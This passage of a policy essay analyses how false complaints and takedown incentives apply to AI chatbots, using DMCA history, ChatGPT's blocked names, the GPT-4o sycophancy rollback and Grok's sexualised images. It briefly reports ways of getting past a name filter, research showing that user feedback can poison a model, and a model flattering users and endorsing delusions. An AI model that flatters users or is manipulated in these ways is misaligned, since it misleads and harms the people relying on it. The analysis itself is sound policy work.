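The Bungie award is the exception, large enough to worry a sender. TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* reports that a YouTuber filed 96 false notices against people who made videos about the company's game *Destiny 2*, and agreed to a judgment of about $84,000 per notice. He had no authority to act for Bungie, and nobody can plausibly claim to be mistaken about that. Proving what a real copyright owner believed is much harder. In the Doeman case, lost streaming revenue came to $360.63, and legal fees made up most of the award.

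Many senders also use false names, so the victim doesn't know whom to sue. After someone copied one of its articles to attack it, Tax Policy Associates wrote *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), which describes complaints from companies that do not exist. Section 512 makes it perjury to falsely claim to represent the copyright owner, but Courtney Radsch, who studies these notices, told Waugh that she knew of no case of anyone enforcing criminal penalties over notices aimed at journalists.

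A simple formula shows why occasional large awards don't solve this. For the sender, a false notice is worth sending if:

r × B > c + q × D

Here r is the chance that the recipient acts on the notice, B the value of the removal to the sender, c the cost of sending the notice, q the chance that the sender pays damages, and D the amount of the damages. Suppose a removal is worth $1,000 to a disgraced businessman, half of his notices succeed, and each costs $20 to send. If one notice in 10,000 leads him to pay $19,000 in damages, each notice gains him $500 on average and costs him $21.90. Multiplying damages by ten would raise his expected cost to only $39.

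If one notice in a hundred succeeded, the expected gain would fall to $10, and paying a freelancer $20 would lose money. An automated notice that costs almost nothing would still be worth sending. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that senders may submit a thousand claims and be satisfied if ten succeed.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no specific penalty for false requests, could be even easier to abuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that platforms do not have to verify a claimant's identity. Civil-society groups warned Congress about abuse before the Act passed. When the removal duties took effect in May 2026, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on platforms to publish figures.

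### Who would gain from a false flag about AI

The copyright cases make it fairly easy to guess who would misuse a flagging system for AI, but they don't show how often. The most obvious candidate is a man convicted of fraud who, under Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, could claim that the chatbot invented his conviction and attach a forged letter from the court. Eliminalia's record suggests that people with real convictions would pay someone to file such claims.

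Political campaigns would have a reason to flag accurate answers about a candidate's record. In the opinion article *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026), Butler complains that politicians already use copyright notices to remove critical news from search results. A campaign could ask thousands of supporters to flag the same answer, and many of them might sincerely think it unfair. To the developer, the flags would look like widespread public concern, and the campaign would only need the block to last until election day.

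A company could report a chatbot's recommendation of a competitor's product as dangerous, much as the T-shirt sellers used notices against rival shops. An AI developer could also falsely flag the outputs of a rival's model. If the flags made that model refuse more harmless requests, the rival might lose some customers.

Other people might provoke a harmful output to report it, perhaps for a bug bounty, publicity or a legal settlement. Safety researchers also provoke harmful outputs to find flaws, so doing this is not dishonest in itself. But the flag becomes misleading if the sender hides the provocation, for example by cropping out a request to write a fictional accusation.

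Brady's kind of extortion would be harder with chatbots, since no user loses an account when a chatbot gives a bad answer. The people at risk would be small developers who publish custom GPTs or apps through a larger company, because someone could demand money in return for not reporting their product.

### Feedback that changes the model

Some senders may not need to persuade a reviewer. Companies can use ratings from ordinary users as training data, so a false rating might influence the model without anyone reading it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training that used "love" reactions from people talking to the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

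*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that someone with only an ordinary user's access could use this kind of feedback to change a model's behaviour for everyone. Hundreds of examples were enough to have a measurable effect, even when the training data also contained honest feedback. The research demonstrates a weakness in training on user feedback, but does not show that anyone has exploited it against a commercial chatbot.

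Because so few people leave feedback, a small group could dominate the feedback on an obscure subject. If a chatbot sent 100,000 messages about a local politician and users reacted to 0.1% of them, it would receive 100 genuine reactions. A campaign that added 300 would supply three-quarters of the total. On a popular subject with 100 million messages, the same 300 would make up less than 1% of reactions. Meta's system also learned from expert ratings and a separate safety model, which might limit the damage, though neither was designed to detect a political campaign.

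### What a successful false flag is worth

A false copyright notice usually removes one page, and people can often find the same information elsewhere, but a false flag that leads to a general block affects every user who asks about the subject. Suppose a drug company wants patients to keep taking one of its medicines, so it falsely reports a chatbot's accurate advice about tapering off the drug. If the developer responds by refusing all such questions, the 50,000 people who might ask them each month would get no answer because of one flag. To do comparable damage with copyright notices, the company would have to get most of the web pages on the subject removed.

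The block may also last longer, because a publisher can notice that an article has disappeared from Google, but patients can't tell that a flag caused a refusal. A narrower response, such as an entry in Volokh's table, would do much less harm.

But the developer can test one person's flag before changing anything. It can check whether its records contain the reported conversation, ask the model the same question several times, and compare the answers with reliable evidence. The convicted fraudster's flag would pass the first two checks, because the chatbot really does mention his conviction, but it would fail the third, because the court record confirms the conviction. A backdated article is harder to expose, but an independent web archive may show which version appeared first.

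Testing also deters false flags without requiring anyone to identify the sender. Suppose a block is worth $10,000 to a fraudster and a flag costs him $20 to send. If half of all false flags succeed, each is worth $5,000 on average. If testing cuts the success rate to one in a thousand, each is worth $10, and he loses money even if nobody sues him.

Whether a developer has time to test the flags depends on how many different answers they concern. A thousand flags about the same answer need only one investigation, so a campaign gains little from sending more of them if the developer judges the evidence rather than the number of complaints. But software could write a thousand false flags about different answers in minutes, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours.

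## Why recipients remove too much, and when they ignore notices

A company can avoid spending 250 hours on checks by blocking everything people complain about, or by ignoring the complaints. Its preference depends mostly on how much each kind of mistake harms the company, which can be very different from the harm to everyone else.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a recipient thinks a notice has a probability p of being valid. If it ignores a valid notice, it loses L on average, in damages, legal fees or bad publicity. If it removes something it should have left alone, it loses c, perhaps because an annoyed customer leaves. Removing is cheaper for the company when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, so the company removes if:

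p > c ÷ (c + L)

Uploaders, readers and victims have losses too. If S is society's total loss from a wrong removal and H is the total harm from ignoring a valid notice, the company should remove only if:

p > S ÷ (S + H)

Suppose L is $100, c is $1, S is $20 and H is $100. The company removes anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful, although removal makes sense for society only above about 17%. If a notice has a 10% chance of being valid, removing the material costs society $18 on average (90% of $20), while leaving it up costs $10 (10% of $100). The company still removes it, because it expects to lose 90 cents by removing the material and $10 by leaving it up.

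If L falls to 50 cents and the other numbers stay the same, the company ignores every notice with less than a 67% chance of being valid. When the chance is 60%, ignoring the notice does $60 of harm on average, and removal would have cost society only $8.

| Penalty for ignoring a valid notice | The company removes above | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| $100 | 1% | It removes a lot that should stay |
| $5 | 17% | Its choice matches society's |
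| $0.50 | 67% | It ignores many notices it should act on |

In the first row, the company removes too much even though the penalty equals the harm, because it bears only a twentieth of the loss from a wrong removal. A legislator could correct this by lowering the penalty to $5 or by making wrong removals cost the company $20.

The company could also check the notice first. Suppose a check takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, costs $2 and is always right. The company wouldn't pay for it under either penalty. With the $100 penalty, it can remove everything without looking and lose at most $1 per notice. With the 50-cent penalty, it can ignore every notice and lose at most 50 cents on each. For society, the check is worth $2 whenever the notice has between a 2% and a 90% chance of being valid. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which makes checking even less attractive to the company.

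### Hosts that remove when in doubt

American copyright law resembles the first row of the table. A court can award up to $150,000 per infringed work, while someone who sends an abusive notice owes only the damages the victim can prove, as Urban and colleagues point out. Hosts have little to fear from their own users, because section 512 protects good-faith removals and many services further limit their liability in their terms of service. If a wrong removal cost a host $100 in lost goodwill and it expected the maximum award for ignoring a valid notice, its threshold for removal would be below 0.1%. Most awards would be smaller, but a cautious lawyer may plan for the maximum.

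Most of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed said they removed material even when they were unsure about the claim. Four said they removed everything they received notices about. At one service, senior staff met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving up material that a notice had wrongly targeted. Another service sometimes asked senders to withdraw notices about likely fair use, but removed the material if the senders refused.

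These accounts come from confidential interviews, so outsiders can't check them, and the services had some reason to present the law as a burden. A more direct test is to send a host a notice that is certainly wrong and see how it responds.

In 2003, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung of Oxford University uploaded part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* to one internet provider in the United States and one in Britain. The text came from a chapter that discusses censorship and the freedom of the press, and it is long out of copyright. They then complained on behalf of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation, using what Villeneuve, writing in *Index on Censorship*, describes as a free email account.

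Reason's *Liberty Lost* (2004) reports that the British provider removed the chapter almost at once, while the American one replied with detailed questions. Ahlert calls the method a "mystery shopper" test in Spiked's *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (2004). Erickson and Kretschmer write in their review of the evidence that the hosts removed the material in nearly all cases, which overstates the result, since only one of the two providers removed it.

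The test shows that a made-up organisation could get a classic text removed, but it covered only two providers, so it can't show how often this would happen or whether British hosts were generally more careless. The American provider may have asked questions because section 512 lists what a notice must contain, or because the employee who handled the complaint was more curious.

Evidence about real videos covers more cases but is harder to interpret. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music parodies uploaded in 2012. Over four years, 40.8% disappeared, and copyright notices accounted for about a third of the removals. Many of the parodies, though probably not all, should have qualified for copyright exceptions, so the study doesn't show how many removals were wrong.

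This also happens outside copyright. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a commentary on the Urban study by a writer with experience of takedown work, compares small copyright operations with the handling of defamation and hate-speech complaints in countries that require removal. The comparison is one practitioner's impression, not a count of lawful posts removed. The EU's Digital Services Act should reduce the pressure to remove somewhat, because a notice counts as knowledge only when the illegality is clear. For a doubtful notice, L should be close to zero if the host trusts regulators and courts to agree that the case was doubtful.

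### Services that reject notices

The formula is consistent with some recipients refusing requests. Wikipedia's parent organisation rejected most of the takedown requests it received in 2014, and several services told Urban and colleagues that they challenged bad requests.

Services find it easiest to reject notices with obvious defects, such as a missing signature or a complaint that isn't about copyright. Search engines generally refuse to remove a site's home page. Many services look harder at first-time senders, and staff at one do a "gut check" that can include checking whether the sender exists. All of these ways to estimate p take little effort. For a misspelled notice from an unknown organisation, the estimate may fall below even a very low threshold, and a reviewer can spot such a notice in seconds.

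Some services also spend far more on difficult cases than the formula predicts. At one large service, up to 15 people might examine a single request. Sites that depend on a loyal community were more willing to refuse requests, partly because users whose work is removed may move to a competitor. For such a site, c might be $20 instead of $1, which would raise its threshold to society's 17%.

Competition for users only partly explains why services resist abuse. Legal staff told Urban and colleagues that they felt obliged to protect their users' freedom of expression, and according to WILMap's reading of the interviews, services resisted abuse more for cultural reasons than for commercial ones. A company's values can therefore change its decisions, but users have no guarantee that those values will last through a change of owner or a bad financial year.

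Even the more resistant services usually complied when a sender with a plausible claim insisted. In *Fiala and Husovec (2018)*, an experiment on the economics of takedown, providers also tended to remove too much under the ordinary rules.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that when ChatGPT tried to write the name "David Mayer", it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. Other users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

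The cause was a filter that checked ChatGPT's answers after the model wrote them, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The same names worked for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, found that adding his middle initial got his name past the filter.

Hood's case is the most clearly linked to a complaint. Fortune (2023) reported that members of the public told Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and had never been charged. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica says OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, says a Techdirt reader noticed about a month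 after the threat that ChatGPT broke when Hood's name came up.

The evidence for the other names is uneven:

| Name | Known complaint | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over the bribery claim | None for his case |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote publicly about a false claim of sexual harassment, but did not sue | None for his case |
| Guido Scorza | Publicised a privacy request to OpenAI | None for his case |
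| Jonathan Zittrain | None | A spot-check found false statements |
| David Faber | None known | None for his case |
| David Mayer | None known | A tool flagged the name by mistake |

Ars Technica said it knew why ChatGPT blocked certain names, and Techdirt objected that it was only guessing. OpenAI later confirmed part of the guess. Zittrain writes in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025) that the company told him it blocked a very small number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about those people. It had introduced the filter in early 2023 and left it largely unchanged. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI added his name because of what it found when it checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors around 2023.

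A complaint was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a block. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023, was not on the list when Ars Technica tested his name.

Most people on the list had no famous namesake, but the filter treated every David Mayer the same. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) quotes Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, on the need to tell apart people who share a name. The block also let strangers interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture.

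OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name within about a week of the first widely read posts. The other five blocks remained at the time, and the company told Zittrain that a more refined tool was on its to-do list. In April 2025, the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley several times and received the same error message.

### Why a correct complaint led to too much blocking

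Hood's complaint was right, so a careful reviewer would still have had to act on it. The mistake was in the remedy. Volokh's notice-and-blocking would have stopped ChatGPT from linking Hood to a bribery conviction, but OpenAI's filter stopped it from mentioning him at all, even to say that he had exposed the bribes.

The same costs can explain this choice. Suppose a narrow filter lets through 5% of the repeated accusations, and each one that gets through would cost the company $100 and do $100 of harm. The filter's expected cost is then $5, both to the company and to society. Blocking the whole name lets nothing through and costs the company only $1 in lost usefulness, but it costs everyone else who needs the name $20. The company therefore blocks the name, even though the narrow filter would be better for society. Blocking the name also saves the company the cost of building a more precise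 filter.

Techdirt describes blocking names as perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, though not one that can last. Turley (2024), a law professor at George Washington University whose name ChatGPT blocked, writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that OpenAI never contacted him and argues that executives may have little motive to correct such a block when they face no liability for it. This is consistent with a small c, since one law professor's absence from ChatGPT probably loses OpenAI very few subscribers.

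OpenAI now has a more careful procedure for personal information. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask it to keep inaccurate or irrelevant details about them out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says the company weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as the person's role in public life and how old the information is. Because OpenAI may refuse a request after this review, the procedure should prevent some excessive removals, including some sought by people trying to hide real convictions.

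The procedure calls for proof of identity and links to the conversations in which the details appeared. The person falsely accused of fraud who has only a colleague's screenshot would have to make ChatGPT repeat the accusation to get a link. Zittrain didn't have to submit anything for the older filter, which he didn't know existed.

### When a developer does nothing

A developer has much less reason to act on the flag about stopping a prescribed medicine, because the advice may break no law and the patient may never sue. L could be close to the 50 cents in the earlier example, even though the harm is far greater.

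Repairing a model also costs more than deleting a file. If F is the cost of the repair, the company acts only if:

p > (F + c) ÷ (L + c)

With L at 50 cents and c at $1, a repair that costs $1 raises the threshold above 100%, so no amount of evidence would make the repair worthwhile for the company. It would be worthwhile for society whenever the flag had more than a 17.5% chance of being right.

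The gap grows when one fault affects many people. Suppose retraining a model costs $10,000 and would spare 1,000 patients $100 of harm each. Retraining would save society $90,000 after costs. But if only one patient complains, with a claim worth $100, the company saves $9,900 by paying the claim instead of retraining. A host rarely faces this choice, because removing one pirated film costs little.

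A company can justify inaction by citing the difficulty of a repair, as OpenAI did with Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or delete inaccurate personal information that ChatGPT had produced about him, and OpenAI refused. According to The Decoder, it said it could block prompts containing his name but could not correct one detail without affecting everything else about him. Schrems's organisation, noyb, complained to the Austrian privacy regulator in April 2024 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to have incorrect data about them corrected. Fortune (2024) identified Schrems as the unnamed public figure in the complaint.

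OpenAI had found a way to satisfy Hood a year earlier, so it could have blocked Schrems's name too, but it refused and left the error uncorrected. It may have refused because a complete block would have been excessive for a minor error, which is a good reason. It may also have worried less about a wrong personal detail than about a false accusation of bribery. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

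Ignoring a complaint is sometimes the right decision. In 2004, a Google search for the word "Jew" returned an antisemitic site first. Google called the result offensive but declined to change it. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the decision, as Zittrain recounts in the Berkman Klein Center collection. Search engines have since become much more willing to intervene. Zittrain attributes this partly to people relying more heavily on the results, which makes a bad result more harmful and so raises H in the formula.

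Bad publicity can push a company to act even when it faces no legal liability. OpenAI began withdrawing its overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, after users complained online. But rarer faults are unlikely to attract that much attention. AI companies will therefore probably overreact to complaints from named people with lawyers, whose names are easy to block, and do too little about faults that are hard to repair and do a little harm to many people. The blocked names and the unanswered reports in the CCDH's test are consistent with this, although two cases can't prove it.

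### A company judging its own product

When OpenAI reviews a flag about ChatGPT, it is judging its own work, and upholding the flag may help the complainant sue.

This can make it safer for a company not to look, as Henderson and colleagues warned. Suppose a flag has a 50% chance of being right, checking it costs $2, and repairing the fault costs $50. If nobody reads the flag, a court may never find that the company knew about the fault, so the expected penalty for ignoring a valid flag is only 50 cents. Once an employee confirms the fault in writing, the penalty rises to $100 and the company has to make the repair. Leaving the flag unread therefore costs the company 25 cents on average, while reading it costs $27 (the $2 check plus half the $50 repair). But an unread flag does $50 of harm to society on average, so society is clearly better off if the company reads it.

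American defamation law limits how far a company can protect itself by avoiding knowledge of faults, since a court can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. A patient who received bad medical advice has no equivalent protection if the advice breaks no law. A company may also want to know about faults because customers leave products that harm them. Companies will differ in how far this commercial incentive outweighs the legal risk of knowing, and outsiders can seldom see how a company decides.

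The developer also controls most of the evidence, while the person complaining may have one screenshot. OpenAI says it assesses accuracy from the information people send with their requests and cannot independently investigate disputed facts. That is reasonable when two outsiders disagree about an event, but less so when the dispute is about what ChatGPT wrote, because OpenAI may have the only complete record.

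Someone who disagrees with OpenAI's decision on personal data can complain to a privacy regulator where the law provides for one. Someone who flags a chatbot's advice about medicine usually has no regulator to complain to, so the company that built the chatbot makes the final decision on whether the advice was dangerous.

Zittrain argues that model makers should not quietly decide what is true, whether on their own or under pressure. He wants a more public process for shaping what models say and an independent record of the choices companies make. The Lumen archive already does part of this for Google Search, though not for privacy requests. Zittrain had no such record to consult when OpenAI put his name on a list. He learned about the block because his students had tried to get ChatGPT to write his name.

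## What removal can mean for a model

A developer can respond to a flag in many ways, from deleting one picture to blocking a name, as OpenAI did, to taking the whole product offline. Broader remedies generally stop more harmful outputs, but they also take more away from people who did nothing wrong.

### Deleting outputs and closing accounts

Deleting a stored conversation or a posted picture takes seconds once someone has decided to do it, and has almost no effect on other users. Deletion is urgent for a sexualised picture of a real person, because every new viewer adds to the harm. But it doesn't change the model. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30% of its answers about a medicine and the developer deletes the first bad answer, there is still a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that at least one of the next ten patients to ask will also get dangerous advice.

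Deletion can also miss copies inside the company. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges, in a proposed class action in California, that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abusive images Grok had made. If so, deleting a posted image would not undo its effect on the model.

A developer can suspend the account of someone who asks for sexualised pictures of a stranger. This is also quick, but other people can make the same request, and the suspended user can open a new account, as the people curl banned did. Suspending users does nothing about the medicine advice, and a mistaken suspension cuts someone off from everything they used the account for.

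### Filters and classifiers

Adding an entry to a filter like Volokh's takes minutes. But a filter that blocks "convicted of fraud" next to a person's name will miss "served two years for cheating investors", and probably the same accusation in Portuguese. Blocking the name alone would bring back the David Mayer problem.

A classifier is a second model that screens what users ask or what the main model produces. It gives each text or picture a score, and the developer blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Because it responds to meaning as well as exact words, it can catch many rephrasings. The developer can change the threshold within minutes, and lowering it blocks more harmful outputs but also more acceptable ones. Training a classifier for a new kind of harm takes longer because it requires examples of both harmful and acceptable outputs.

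Suppose 100,000 patients a month ask a chatbot about stopping a certain medicine, and 2% get a dangerous answer. The table compares four ways of responding to the problem, using invented accuracy rates.

| Response | Dangerous answers that still reach patients each month | Good answers blocked each month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delete the reported answer | 2,000 | 0 |
| Filter the reported sentence, catching 5% of dangerous answers | 1,900 | 0 |
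| Use a classifier that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 1% of good answers | 200 | 980 |
| Refuse every question about stopping the medicine | 0 | 98,000 |

The classifier is clearly the best of these if a dangerous answer does much more harm than a blocked good one. But it blocks nearly five good answers for every dangerous one that gets through, and the developer has to avoid applying it to unrelated conversations. If it screened a billion outputs a day and blocked 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about ten million harmless answers daily.

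Some facts can't be established from the output alone. An image classifier may recognise a person in underwear, but it can't determine whether that person agreed to the picture. A developer that wants to prevent non-consensual images therefore has to verify consent or refuse a whole category of edits. Refusing is much easier, but it also stops a fashion model from editing her own swimwear photographs.

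### Changing the instructions or training the model again

Most chatbots receive hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The developer could add a sentence instructing the chatbot to tell patients to talk to their doctor before they stop a prescribed medicine. This can take effect within hours because the model doesn't change. But models don't always follow instructions, and if a health app supplies its own system prompt, that prompt may not include the new sentence. The instruction can also be wrong for some patients. Someone whose throat is swelling after a first dose needs emergency help and shouldn't wait for an appointment.

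Further training changes the model's own tendencies. In one common method, the model answers many prompts, scoring systems rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. These ratings are called reward signals. This can easily take weeks, because the developer would need suitable medical questions, a reliable way to rate the answers, and tests to check that nothing else had become worse.

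Training can cover rephrasings that no filter would catch, but its side effects are harder to predict. If most of the new examples reward refusing, the model may start refusing related questions, such as what to do after missing a dose. The developer can check for this by asking 1,000 harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones, before and after the change. If refusals rise from 20 to 70, patients have lost answers to another 5% of these harmless questions.

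### How OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how further training can cause a fault, and how quickly a developer can reverse it. The update made the model overly agreeable, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the causes and gives the dates.

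OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It thought the signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Honest ratings of individual answers thus helped make the model worse overall.

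Ratings also made the update look safe. The small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April 2025:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
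- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users complained publicly before the withdrawal, and Dai and colleagues credit the number of posts about the same problem with getting OpenAI's attention. OpenAI lists user feedback among several signals it was monitoring, so the complaints may not have been the only reason it acted. Posting also let users explain that the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, whereas a thumbs-up recorded only that someone liked an answer.

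OpenAI could quickly return to an earlier version of ChatGPT because it still had one that behaved better. Doing so also removed whatever was good in the update, including attempts to improve ChatGPT's memory and give it fresher data. Returning to an earlier version can fix only a recent fault. If every version of a chatbot invents criminal convictions, the developer has no earlier version without the fault.

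OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also promised to refine its training and system prompts. The withdrawal gave OpenAI time to work on these slower fixes.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Sometimes a developer wants to keep information out of a model entirely, such as how to make a particular weapon. The developer can leave the subject out of the training data, which usually means waiting for the next model, or train an existing model to perform badly on the subject, which researchers call unlearning.

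Unlearning can hide knowledge without erasing it. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may answer them again after a little more training on related text. To confirm the removal, a developer therefore has to repeat the old questions and also try to restore the knowledge, measuring how much effort that takes.

Removing harmful knowledge from a model can also remove related knowledge. Facts about overdoses that could help a poisoner also help a nurse, and a model that has lost them may give the nurse a confident but wrong answer. That could be worse than a refusal, after which the nurse would at least know to look elsewhere.

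Unlearning is the wrong fix for most outputs that the public flags. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for someone, the model has no record of that conviction to remove. A chatbot that gives bad advice about a medicine probably needs more information about the drug rather than less.

### The Grok images

In December 2025 and January 2026, Grok kept producing sexualised images while the company behind it relied on deleting them. Grok is built into the social network X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

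Estimates of the scale of Grok's sexualised output vary because researchers counted different things. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of about 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal attire. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

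The highest estimate comes from CCDH, the group that tested OpenAI's reporting form. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days and judged 65% of them sexualised. That implies about three million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). CCDH's definition included images of people in underwear or swimwear (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine who had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). The number of non-consensual or illegal images is therefore probably lower than three million.

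Even the lower estimates far exceeded what a notice system could handle. If someone had reported every image in CCDH's estimate and each report had taken three minutes to review, X would have needed nearly 2,300 reviewers on duty every day for six hours each. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

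Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that several accounts asked Grok to sexualise a photograph she had posted, and that some of the resulting images showed her without her hijab. She says she reported them to Grok and X around 2 January, and that X then hid them only from her. If she is right, the images seemed to her to have been removed while everyone else could still see them. She went to the police the day after reporting them, and more than a week later they advised her to make her account private. She sued in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) notes that her allegations remain unproven.

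The company's changes came in stages, as regulators started to intervene:

- **5 January 2026:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*.
- **8–9 January:** X limited Grok's image feature to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make the images, but it didn't stop a subscriber from making them.
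- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** X restricted the feature further, but Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress people.
- **15 January:** Ofcom welcomed the new measures but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

Some governments banned Grok, the broadest remedy available to them. Malaysia was among them, and some of the bans ended after the company introduced safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). A ban works quickly and doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad image, but it also stops people from using Grok to summarise an article or fix a spreadsheet. A company that withdraws its own product takes away those uses everywhere. X could have taken a much narrower step by switching off only the editing of photographs of real people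 while it worked out which edits were safe.

The legal cases are still unresolved. In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had decided in February that xAI, the model's developer, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so the case concerns only the social network.

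The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA assessed Grok. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes*, describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. Both states allege that the companies behind Grok misled consumers about its safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

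It is unclear how well the changes worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, describes tests in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people shown had not consented. The article doesn't date the tests, so they may not reflect how Grok behaves now.

### Removing one image or preventing the next

A duty to remove an image ends when the image is gone, but a duty to prevent equivalent images, which lawyers sometimes call staydown, continues for as long as the model runs. The 48-hour rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a duty to remove. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have made about 547,000 more sexualised images in those 48 hours.

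A host can fairly easily prevent copies of an uploaded film by calculating a digital fingerprint of the file and blocking later uploads that match it. Some fingerprints still match after someone crops or compresses the picture. But if a user asks Grok to undress the same woman again, it produces a new picture with a different pose and background, and the old fingerprint may not match. Each removal achieves less when a model's outputs vary more, which strengthens the case for making the developer prevent the whole group of similar outputs.

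The EU has adopted a rule of this kind. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images and "correct observed or reported misuse". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller firms.

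The reference to reported misuse gives public flags a new role, because a record of similar flags could help show that a provider's safeguards are inadequate. A provider that deletes the reported picture may not have corrected anything if the same request still produces such pictures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards, so a provider doesn't necessarily have to retrain its model.

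To prevent equivalents, someone must decide what counts as equivalent. An edit can fall under the ban only if it exposes more of a person's intimate parts or alters sexual activity. A picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini may therefore fall outside it, although CCDH would have counted that picture as sexualised. A provider that fears a large fine will probably block more than the law requires, including some medical illustrations and works of art.

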